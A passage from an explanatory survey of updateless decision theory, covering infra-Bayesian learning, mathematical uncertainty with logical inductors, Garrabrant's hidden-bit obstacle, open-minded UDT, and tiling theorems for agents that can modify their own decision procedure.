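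The agent therefore expects the large box to be empty whatever its policy. It learns to take both boxes when the large one is empty, which earns it $1,000, and has no preference about what to do when the large one is full. An agent following UDT would leave the small box and receive $1,000,000.

This problem violates a condition that Gelb calls pseudocausality. The condition fails when a worse policy differs from every best policy only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. Someone who would take both boxes if the large box were full always finds it empty, and then acts just as the best policy prescribes. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because the coin lands heads half the time, so an agent that pays has a chance to contradict a forecast of "refuse".

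A little noise also helps. If the predictor fills the large box by mistake in 1% of rounds, the agent can refute a wrong forecast in those rounds. The chance that the forecast goes unrefuted for 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Over enough rounds, the best policy is then to leave the small box when the agent sees that the large one is full, although this policy has no advantage in a single round. Gelb proves that whenever pseudocausality holds, the agent's loss approaches the lowest possible loss as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

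Kosoy and Appel say that the version with an infinite reward can be extended to every problem of this kind, though with "some mathematical ugliness". The extension treats a contradicted forecast as infinitesimally likely and infinitely rewarding, even where its probability is zero. Kosoy said on AXRP that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes", which is more true of this extended version than of the versions that suit learning.

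Later work has focused on learning. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the regret of an agent that chooses repeatedly with such beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard reinforcement learning in the worst case. These guarantees, like those for bounded inductive rationality, require that the agent can recover from its early mistakes. But an infra-Bayesian agent can also evaluate an irreversible choice it faces only once, because it calculates a policy's value from its hypotheses without trying the policy first.

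## Which beliefs should an updateless agent decide from when it is uncertain about mathematics?

Under UDT, an agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held before it observed anything. For a coin toss, those beliefs are easy to identify, because the agent gave heads a probability of one half until the coin landed. Mathematical beliefs have no such starting point, because a reasoner with limited time changes them by thinking. Earlier beliefs reflect less thought, so UDT seems to require this agent to decide from its worst beliefs.

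### A digit of π instead of a coin

Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π that the agent has not calculated. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on an odd digit. The agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, so it values a policy of paying at ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. It then calculates the digit and finds it is odd. The agent will refuse to pay if it decides from what it now knows, but will pay if it decides from its earlier beliefs.

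Paying is harder to defend here than with a coin, because the coin could have landed the other way but there is no possible world in which this digit is even. One reader of Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* would pay after a coin toss but leans toward never paying over a digit, because a different digit might conflict with other things the reader knows. It is also unclear how much else should change when we falsely suppose that the digit is even. Demski expects that if the digit were even, people would eventually discover this. Yet in that case Omega has to predict what the agent would do after finding the digit to be odd.

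An agent that always uses its latest mathematical knowledge can do badly too. In Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor, it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 because it acts on its simulation of the predictor. So the choice of mathematical beliefs matters even if nobody ever makes an offer about π.

### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how an agent can lose by knowing more than a predictor. Each day, the agent takes either $5 or $10. The agent knows the value of a bit, while the predictor gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. The predictor is otherwise far more powerful than the agent, and can forecast exactly what the agent would do if given a false value for the bit. When the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward, say $100, if the predictor forecasts that the agent would take the $5 when the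 bit is 0.

| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that explores and uses a logical inductor nevertheless learns to take the $10 every day, because each exploration confirms that the $10 bill brings $5 more, whether the bit is 0 or 1. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would do if the bit were 0, and today's choice doesn't change that. When the bit is 0, there is no reward to win.

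The agent would do better if it didn't know the bit. It would then have to take the same bill in both cases, and would average $55 by taking the $5 bill or $10 by taking the $10 bill. It would learn this difference from experience, since the predictor foresees even its explorations. Knowing the bit therefore costs the agent $45 a day.

Just before learning the bit, the agent would want to bind itself to take the $5 if the bit is 0, which would raise its average payoff from $10 to $57.50. Garrabrant considers this wish a serious fault in a decision theory, because an agent that followed the theory would want to replace it. The same structure appears in poker and in keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still decline to answer certain questions, even though this does them some social harm, so that declining reveals nothing when they do have a secret.

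If the agent had an ordinary Bayesian prior, UDT would solve the problem. The agent would go back to the prior, compare the four policies in the table, and choose the one worth $57.50. Garrabrant did not know how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a prior that the agent can return to.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

An inductor's guarantees concern the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that its early prices can be almost anything. An agent that used those early prices in place of a prior, as the obvious substitute, would be choosing its whole policy based on more or less arbitrary judgments.

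Poor starting beliefs don't by themselves stop an updateless agent from learning, since its policy can make its actions depend on what it finds out later. Slepnev gave an example in the comments on *In defense of open-minded UDT*. One of two envelopes holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which one holds the money. An agent whose prior is that the $100 is in whichever envelope the calculation names will do the calculation and open that envelope if it has time, and will open neither if it doesn't. Martín Soto makes a similar point in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*: an updateless agent may plan to use future information if that looks best under its prior, and plan to ignore it where other agents could exploit its response.

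However, how good the plan is depends on the agent's early beliefs about what the information means. Suppose the agent initially believes that the calculation has a 5% chance of naming the wrong envelope. Opening the envelope it names is then worth 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $10,000 = −$405, so the agent opens neither. If the agent also initially believed that every later check of the calculation would be uninformative, no amount of checking would change its decision.

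*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy for using what a longer-running inductor learns. In the hidden-bit problem, the short run would have to last until the inductor learns how the predictor hands out rewards, but end before it learns that day's bit. The agent could then choose the policy worth $57.50.

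It is difficult to choose how long the short run should be. If it has already calculated the digit of π that Omega asks about, the agent refuses to pay, just as it would without an updateless part. If the run is too short, its prices are nearly arbitrary. The post presents the method as a direct way around the known difficulties, but not as a promising source of the insight a real solution should provide.

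Another approach uses a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that never sees any proofs. Its beliefs form a proper probability distribution at every stage, so it has something like a prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this was not enough, because the agent is updateless about which logical theory it is in, meaning which set of statements will turn out to be true. It needed to be updateless about what particular computations return.

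*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asks whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle, how to judge actions the agent doesn't take, would also solve the second. It supposes that the agent has a trusted set of axioms for reasoning about computations that might have gone differently. If these axioms prove that the agent would have earned a certain amount with another strategy, the agent accepts this over its own intuition. This could plausibly replace going back to earlier beliefs, but it requires an account of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has. In 2023, Dai listed this gap among the problems UDT had raised, along with the question of whether any such account would lead to reasonable decisions. By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, and knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list.

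### A mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues start by asking how UDT treats ordinary evidence. In their variation on counterfactual mugging, Omega's coin is biased, and every bias from 0% to 100% heads is equally likely. Omega first tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then makes the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay the agent $100, depending on what the agent would have done after heads.

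Whether the agent should pay depends on which demonstrations Omega considers when the last toss lands tails. In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it saw. If h is the probability of heads given that demonstration, a policy of paying after it has an expected value of (1 − h) × $100 − h × $10, which is positive when h is below 10/11, or about 91%. The agent should therefore pay after eight heads in eight tosses, when h is 9/10, but refuse after ten heads in ten tosses, when h is 11/12.

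In Version B, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying after heads. A decision to pay after ten heads now raises the agent's chance of a reward after every demonstration, including those that made tails likely. The effect of adding "pay after ten heads" to the agent's policy, measured before any toss, is:

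| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | $0.76 | $0.83 | −$0.08 |
| Version B | $8.33 | $0.83 | +$7.50 |

The expected cost is the same in both versions, because the agent sees ten heads followed by another head with probability 1/12. In Version A, the agent gets the reward only if it sees ten heads followed by a tail, which has probability 1/132. In Version B, ten heads account for one sixth of the cases in which the last toss lands heads, so the decision adds one sixth to the chance of a reward whenever the last toss lands tails. By the same reasoning, the expected reward is ten times the expected cost for any other demonstration. The agent should therefore always pay, as if the coin were fair.

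UDT 1.1 thus uses the evidence if and only if Omega does. Whenever its choice after one observation has a negligible effect on the other cases, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated, as with Dai's urn.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats its own calculations in the same way. The agent would use a digit of π it had calculated if nothing in the world depended on what it would have done had the digit been different. Its early ignorance would then do little harm, because it would act on that ignorance only when another agent's forecast made doing so worthwhile. But the agent must also rely on its early beliefs to judge which choices affect which cases, and those beliefs may be no more accurate about this than about π.

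### When thinking is the observation

The comparison with tosses assumes that we can list what the agent might observe, but it is unclear what belongs on that list when the agent learns by thinking. New theorems are one candidate, though the agent's knowledge also includes the guesses it draws from them with limited time. Demski and colleagues therefore count the agent's entire state of belief as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every set of prices the inductor might have.

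UDT has to weigh each possible observation by its probability, and here each observation is a sentence stating all the probabilities an inductor assigns on a given day. The inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences that day, and the sentence stating them all is far longer than any of these, so the inductor has not assigned it a probability.

Eisenstat's unpublished answer is Bayesian logical induction, which an appendix to the paper describes. It starts from an inductor whose prices obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. Eisenstat separates the "small" sentences, which the market really prices, from the "large" ones, which it does not. The logical induction criterion leaves the prices of large sentences free, so one can set them by rule without spoiling the inductor. Two rules do most of the work:

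- Conditional on a sentence that states a future day's price list, every other sentence has the probability which that list gives it. If the agent conditions on the lists for two days, the later list counts.
- Today's price of a sentence is the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by the probability of each list.

Suppose "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 90 cents or 40 cents. By the second rule, the two lists must have probabilities of 20% and 80%, since 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. If the price then rises to 90 cents, the agent has made an ordinary Bayesian update on an observation to which it had given a probability of 20%. It could therefore have decided the day before what to do in that case, which is what UDT requires. (Eisenstat rounds the prices so that the number of possible lists stays finite, and the rounding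 has to become finer quickly enough to preserve the inductor's properties.)

These rules still allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which is absurd but makes the weighted average correct automatically. Every real change in price would then have probability zero, and the agent would have no reason to plan for it. This certainty would probably conflict with the agent's small beliefs, since an inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's rules capture part of what makes large beliefs reasonable but leave out something important.

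An updateless agent also needs to know what would follow from taking an action in a given state of belief, and a sentence about that is large too. Demski and colleagues suggest two further rules. The first is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. The second, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something about every case should believe it about each particular case, even if the sentence for that case is large. An agent that has learned that the $10 bill pays $10 whatever the agent's prices are would then expect $10 from the bill under any specific list of prices.

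They conjecture that some version of these rules would let UDT 1.0 work under mathematical uncertainty, but have no proof. Soto and Demski had already specified a version of UDT for logical inductors in a 2023 report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, by adding other conditions of rationality. The 2025 paper, which Demski co-wrote, calls that version "not a very good one". A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, assumes the 2025 rules without deriving them.

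### Thoughts that no plan can cover

Alexander Appel, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, doubts that an agent can plan for all its own thoughts. *UDT1.01*, a series Appel published under the username Diffractor (2024), is an attempt to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. It separates plannable observations, for which an agent can fix a response in advance, from unplanned ones. What the agent sees in its environment is usually plannable. The numbers it calculates while choosing a plan, such as the expected utility of making a sandwich when it is in the kitchen but not hungry, are unplanned. They influence its choice as much as anything it sees, but its table of planned responses doesn't include them.

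One could add them to the table, but filling in the larger table would take more calculation, and the results would again be unplanned. The table also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 possible situations, and recording how an act in each one affects each of the others takes about a million numbers.

In the simplest version of Diffractor's model, every version of the agent agrees about how an act in one situation influences the others, so the earliest version can dictate the policy for all of them. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains that this no longer works if the agent has to discover these influences by thinking, because the earliest version hasn't yet done that thinking and doesn't know which policy to dictate.

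Diffractor therefore asks for less than full updatelessness, requiring only that an agent that uses its unplanned thoughts never do worse, by its own estimate, than it would by committing in advance to an act that ignores them. In UDT1.01, the agent plans which algorithm to run in each plannable situation, and the algorithm then works with whatever the agent has calculated by that time. Under certain assumptions, mixing a small amount of UDT1.01 into any such plan improves it at least as much as mixing in any competing algorithm. UDT1.01 itself makes small adjustments of the same kind, shifting the agent's choice toward acts that raise its estimated utility across all situations, not just the present one.

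This gives a bounded agent a reason to respect its other branches without having a complete plan from the start. But Diffractor calls the assumptions worryingly strong, and could not simply use a logical inductor for the estimates. The series was planned to have ten parts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its index lists only five.

### The case for updating after all

The repairs so far try to make early beliefs safe to use. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that an agent should not be bound by them. An agent that updates may eventually overcome a poor prior, but one that is updateless about mathematics may follow a foolish strategy forever because of an early mathematical mistake. Wyeth also found that updateless decision theorists disagreed about how far back an agent should go for its beliefs. Some would go back to before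 the agent existed, in case someone studied its code when deciding whether to create it, but the agent had no beliefs then.

Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* shows that even a broad and open prior can cause this trouble. Such a prior may include "lizard worlds", where powerful lizards reward agents for refusing Omega, as No-mega does. With $10 and $100 at stake, a 1% chance of lizards who pay $10,000 is enough to make refusing the better policy. The agent then refuses Omega even when it can see that there are no lizards, because under UDT it never lowers that 1%.

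A commenter objected that lizards who punish a policy should be about as likely as lizards who reward it. Demski conceded overstating the case, but still expects that an agent with a broad prior will often respond more to imaginary possibilities than to what it knows about its own situation. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary Bayesians can also have strange priors, such as a belief in a god who will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that UDT has this problem as well as the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to deal with.

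The same difficulty arises when an agent has to learn what to value. Suppose either rainbows or puppies matter, with equal probability, and the agent will find out which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. The agent should wait until it finds out, then fill the world with whichever matters. Demski then adds "nosy neighbors", versions of the two value systems that care just as much about what the agent would have made if it had learned the opposite.

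| Policy | Ordinary values | Nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever matters | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

With nosy values, the updateless agent makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. Slepnev asked when such values would make sense. Demski replied that a utility function may assign value to mathematical facts, and that some computations are good models of worlds the agent isn't in. But Demski's argument doesn't depend on whether such values make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that an agent can reject only by learning.

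Demski's remedy is to restrict the prior. Let P₀, P₁, P₂, ... be the agent's beliefs at successive times. For each Pₙ, there should be a time after which all the agent's actions agree with what UDT recommends on Pₙ. The agent then still follows UDT with P₀ in the long run, but P₀ must be a prior on which UDT eventually recommends deferring to what the agent learns. This requirement excludes some worlds altogether, such as one where Omega keeps asking about the same digit of π and the agent knows the digit under P₁ but not under P₀. In that world, UDT would always recommend paying on P₀ and refusing on P₁.

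A looser proposal lets the agent revise the prior itself, either when it thinks of new possibilities or when it reflects on what makes a prior reasonable. One of the people who formulated open-minded updatelessness explained in a comment on Demski's post that this was the original idea. It answers the objection in *Embedded Agency* that an earlier self can't foresee every situation, but the agent needs a rule for distinguishing a revision of the prior from an ordinary update.

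One reader of Soto and Demski's report proposed that the agent update on everything it calculates but remain updateless about what it sees. Such an agent would do badly if offers about digits of π were common, but the reader saw no reason to expect many of them, and an agent that did expect them could commit itself beforehand. Garrabrant's examples of poker and secrets don't count against this proposal, because a hidden card is something the agent sees. Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor is an objection to it, because the agent loses $999,000 there by using the result of a calculation.

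Wyeth proposes instead that the agent use everything it currently knows, including mathematics, to choose a policy for the future, and that it compare policies as an evidential decision theorist would. The agent would commit to one-boxing before meeting a predictor it expected to meet, and Wyeth thinks it reasonable to ask no more than that. It might also have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to commit, in which case its commitments would rest on better beliefs. Wyeth concedes that this is not guaranteed, because an agent that is free to modify itself may start doing so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. It would then choose its policy using beliefs about as poor as the ones UDT uses.

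## Can an updateless agent with uncertain beliefs trust its own later choices?

An agent that can edit its own code has reason to keep its way of deciding only if it expects its later choices to be good. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. They treat tiling as a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails the test in Newcomb's problem, because a causal agent that expects to meet the predictor would rather become a one-boxer.

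UDT agents seem likely to trust their own later choices, because they already do what they would have wanted to commit to. But Demski knew of no tiling theorem for UDT when writing *In defense of open-minded UDT*, so it was an open question whether an updateless agent would stay updateless. The 2025 theorems are a first attempt to answer it, and they avoid an obstacle that had held up earlier work on agents that rely on proof.

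### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that an act is safe. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system S and wants to build a successor that also uses S. It would like to argue as follows:

1. If the successor performs an act, S proves that the act is safe.
2. If S proves that an act is safe, the act is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

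Line 1 follows from the successor's code. But by Löb's theorem, S proves line 2 for a particular act only if it already proves that the act is safe. The agent would have to check all the successor's acts in advance, which leaves little reason to build a successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also applies to an agent's trust in itself, because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, an agent's future self is part of its environment.

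The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but this means its logic must weaken at every step. Let S₁ be S with added axioms stating that whatever S proves is true. An agent that reasons in S₁ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses S. S₂ adds the same trust in S₁, and each later system adds trust in the one before it. An agent that starts with S₁₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈, and so on until the tenth successor, which has only S and can't approve another successor that uses S.

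*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to find proofs for it. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that A is provable, but it can't infer that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the proof will pass.

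Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A doesn't solve the problem for some general statements. Let A(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof in S of 0 = 1. S can prove that, for every n, A(n) is provable. Either n encodes no such proof, which a mechanical check confirms, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove that A(n) is true for every n, because that would prove its own consistency.

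Weaver's remedy adds the concept of an "assertible" statement, one for which a perfect rational justification exists. The enlarged system has the axiom "if A, then A is assertible" but not the reverse. It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and if the original system S is sound, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. A designer could therefore let the machine act on anything it proves assertible. The machine still can't infer that an assertible statement is true, so the trust comes from the designer who set the rule.

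Standard models of knowledge and belief have the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics commonly used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails when provability is replaced with high probability. This removes the obstacle but doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trust itself. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that he lost interest in proof-based solutions, partly because maximizing expected value better describes how agents behave. An agent that maximizes expected value can trust its later self without a guarantee about each act, as long as it expects at least as much utility from leaving that self alone as from changing it.

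### A robot with a soldering iron

Demski and colleagues model self-modification as an action that forces the agent's policy to give certain responses to certain observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not change the agent. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to solder in a way that would fool any onlooker.

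Suppose the robot can do nothing, solder, or pretend to solder on Monday, and take the train or the bus on Friday. Soldering forces it to take the train. The effective policy is the policy without self-modification that produces the same outward behavior:

| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | solder | bus |
| Effective policy | pretend to solder | train |

The policy has the robot take the bus on Friday, but the rewired robot takes the train. To find the effective policy, one replaces each self-modifying action with its counterpart, fills in the responses that the modification forces, and repeats until no self-modification is left. Demski and colleagues allow only decision problems where this process ends and gives a single result, which excludes problems where modifications undo one another forever.

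An agent trusts its later self, relative to some set of modifications, if it doesn't strictly prefer to make any of them. It may still be indifferent to some of them, and none of the three theorems rules out a modification that leaves expected utility unchanged.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1, which picks a complete policy, needs one assumption, policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair world, agents may be punished for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for running on a certain type of processor or being written in C++.

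The proof relies on the fact that an effective policy contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. A self-modifying policy therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, and the agent can always do as well without modifying itself. For the robot, pretending to solder and then taking the train has the same expected utility as soldering.

Fairness excludes some ordinary reasons for an agent to change itself. The theorem would not apply if soldering saved the robot an hour of calculation on Friday, or if someone paid robots whose wiring was easy to inspect, because soldering and pretending would then have different values.

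Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses everything, so there is no separate later decision for the agent to trust. They want to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which is that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do and has to trust it based on more abstract properties. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski rejects results based on reflective oracles for the same reason, since it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee.

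### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 calculates the response to each observation separately, so it fits the principle better. But it can give an agent a good reason to rewire itself. In the earlier red and green button problem, an agent that is nearly sure it will press red in the second round also presses red in the first, and gets $5 instead of $10. It would press green and rewire itself to press green again if it could.

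The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination. This means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes on that observation. The buttons violate this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green in one round looks worse.

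With policy fairness and policy coordination, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the robot strictly prefers soldering on Monday to every action that doesn't modify it. Its actual policy then includes soldering.
2. By fairness, its effective policy is just as good as its actual policy.
3. By coordination, the Monday action in the effective policy, pretending to solder, looks at least as good as soldering.
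4. This contradicts step 1.

The proof depends almost entirely on the coordination condition. Fairness guarantees an equally good policy that doesn't include soldering, and coordination then directly implies that this policy's Monday action is no worse. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The theorem still narrows down what can go wrong, since a UDT 1.0 agent that wants to rewire itself in a fair world must have a coordination problem.

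### Reasoning about a choice the agent can't predict

The third theorem tries to derive the agent's trust from what it knows about its own decision rule. It replaces the two earlier assumptions with five others, which for the robot amount to the following:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
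- Fine-grained fairness: soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot's policy already assigns the train to Friday.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the robot is certain that on Friday it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 rates highest, though it need not know which one that is.
- Action coordination: the robot is certain that the Friday action with the highest rating on its own also belongs to the best pair, meaning the best combination of a Friday action with a Monday action that doesn't modify the robot.
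- Faith in joint argmax: suppose the robot assumes only that its Friday action will be "the one in the best pair", without knowing which action this describes. With a suitable Monday action, it must then expect at least as much utility as the best pair would give.

Let the train be worth 8 and the bus 5, whichever ordinary action the robot takes on Monday. The proof compares soldering with leaving Friday's choice open:

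1. By fine-grained fairness, soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder and then taking the train, which is 8.
2. The best pair is worth at least that much.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot can replace the name of the Friday action in that pair with the description "the one in the best pair", and its expected utility doesn't fall.
4. By action coordination, this description picks out the same action as "the one that UDT 1.0 rates highest on Friday".
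5. The robot is already certain that it will take the action UDT 1.0 rates highest, so assuming this adds nothing and can be dropped.
6. What remains is the expected utility of the best ordinary action on Monday. It is therefore at least as high as that of soldering.

From step 3 on, the robot reasons only about a description of its later choice and relies on the fact that its later self will follow the same rule, so it never has to know that it will take the train.

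An appendix to the paper proves an earlier version of the result under the assumption that knowing one response never changes which response is best elsewhere. This assumption can fail when a robot buys a train ticket or a bus pass on Monday and chooses how to travel on Friday. Suppose that with a ticket, taking the train is worth 8 and the bus 3, while with a bus pass, the train is worth 2 and the bus 5. The best Friday action then depends on what the robot bought. The newer assumption can still hold. If the robot is 90% likely to buy the ticket, the train has an expected value of 7.4 and the bus 3.2, and the train also belongs to the best pair, ticket and train.

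### What faith in joint argmax requires

Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent's estimate of the result must be as high as if it could predict its action, though it doesn't have to predict it. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle.

Combined with the others, this assumption is stricter than the comparison suggests. Suppose the robot gives a 70% probability to taking the train on Friday and 30% to taking the bus. If it leaves the choice open, it expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. Soldering is worth 8, so the robot solders. Even if it were 99% sure of taking the train, it would expect 7.97, which is still less than 8. An average of several values equals the highest only if the lower ones have no weight. So if the robot's probabilities obey the ordinary rules, it must be certain that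 it will take one of the best Friday actions. It can be unsure only about which one, if several are equally good.

This certainty again makes some expected utilities undefined. If the robot is certain that it won't take the bus, its expected utility conditional on taking the bus is 0 divided by 0. The proof compares pairs of actions, and some of these pairs then have no defined value. For the third theorem to cover an agent that makes a real choice on Friday, something other than ordinary conditional probability must determine the value of the action it doesn't take.

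The assumptions also contain expectations within expectations, because the robot has to judge the results of a later expected-utility calculation. Demski and colleagues suggest that the reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues could make such beliefs consistent. But no program can compute the coherent probabilities that satisfy that principle, so the improved theorem would still be unrealistic.

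The model also severely limits self-modification. In the model, a modification always succeeds and affects one response. A real agent would edit its source code, which could change a vast number of responses at once and might not work as intended. Demski and colleagues expect that they can loosen this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good. The researchers describe all their results as "mathematical sketches".

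### Approximate trust

*Tiling Without Omniscience* allows the agent's trust in its later choice to fall short by ε. The shortfall stays the same through the rest of the proof, so the agent can't expect to gain more than ε by modifying itself. The robot that is 70% sure of the train has a shortfall of 0.9, which is exactly what it gains by soldering. If it is 99% sure, the shortfall and the gain are both 0.03.

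The follow-up also considers agents that face the same decisions repeatedly and learn by testing promises, as in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues. Under suitable conditions, the average shortfall tends to zero. This form of trust is more plausible than the one the original theorem requires, but an average over many rounds offers limited protection against a permanent change, because an agent could still strictly prefer to rewire itself in one early round.

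Small errors about values are not the only difficulty. The agent's Monday choice may also be evidence about its Friday choice, as in this example from the follow-up, with neutral labels for the actions:

| | X on Friday | Y on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| A on Monday | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B on Monday | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B whatever the agent does on Friday. But suppose the agent believes that on Friday it will choose Y if it chose A, and X if it chose B. A is then worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so it chooses B. If it could choose A and force itself to choose X, it would get 0.9, so it has a reason to modify itself. One version of the new theorem rules out this case by assuming that neither choice carries information about the other.

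Another version drops that assumption and requires only that the agent's actual Monday action be the best response to every possible Friday action. The agent can check this condition itself, but the best policy overall may not meet it, so the agent may trust a policy that is only the best of those that meet the condition.

In a third version, the agent commits to exploring. It tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently, and learns what each pair is worth. It never has to try soldering, because fine-grained fairness gives soldering the same value as pretending to solder and then taking the train. This version assumes nothing about how the values of different pairs are related, but it requires many rounds and a constant average reward for each pair. The average reward is not constant in Garrabrant's problem where a predictor uses the agent's own logical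 inductor, because the bonus for the same act depends on the agent's habits.

All these versions assume that the agent and its later self share one set of beliefs. If a successor ran its own logical inductor, the agent would have to decide how far to trust beliefs that differ from its own, and the follow-up leaves this case open. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical inductors, which Demski hoped to improve. MATS's profile *Abram Demski* describes a more recent project about when one inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other represents progress in AI. Demski sets updatelessness aside in this project and models agents that update on what they learn.
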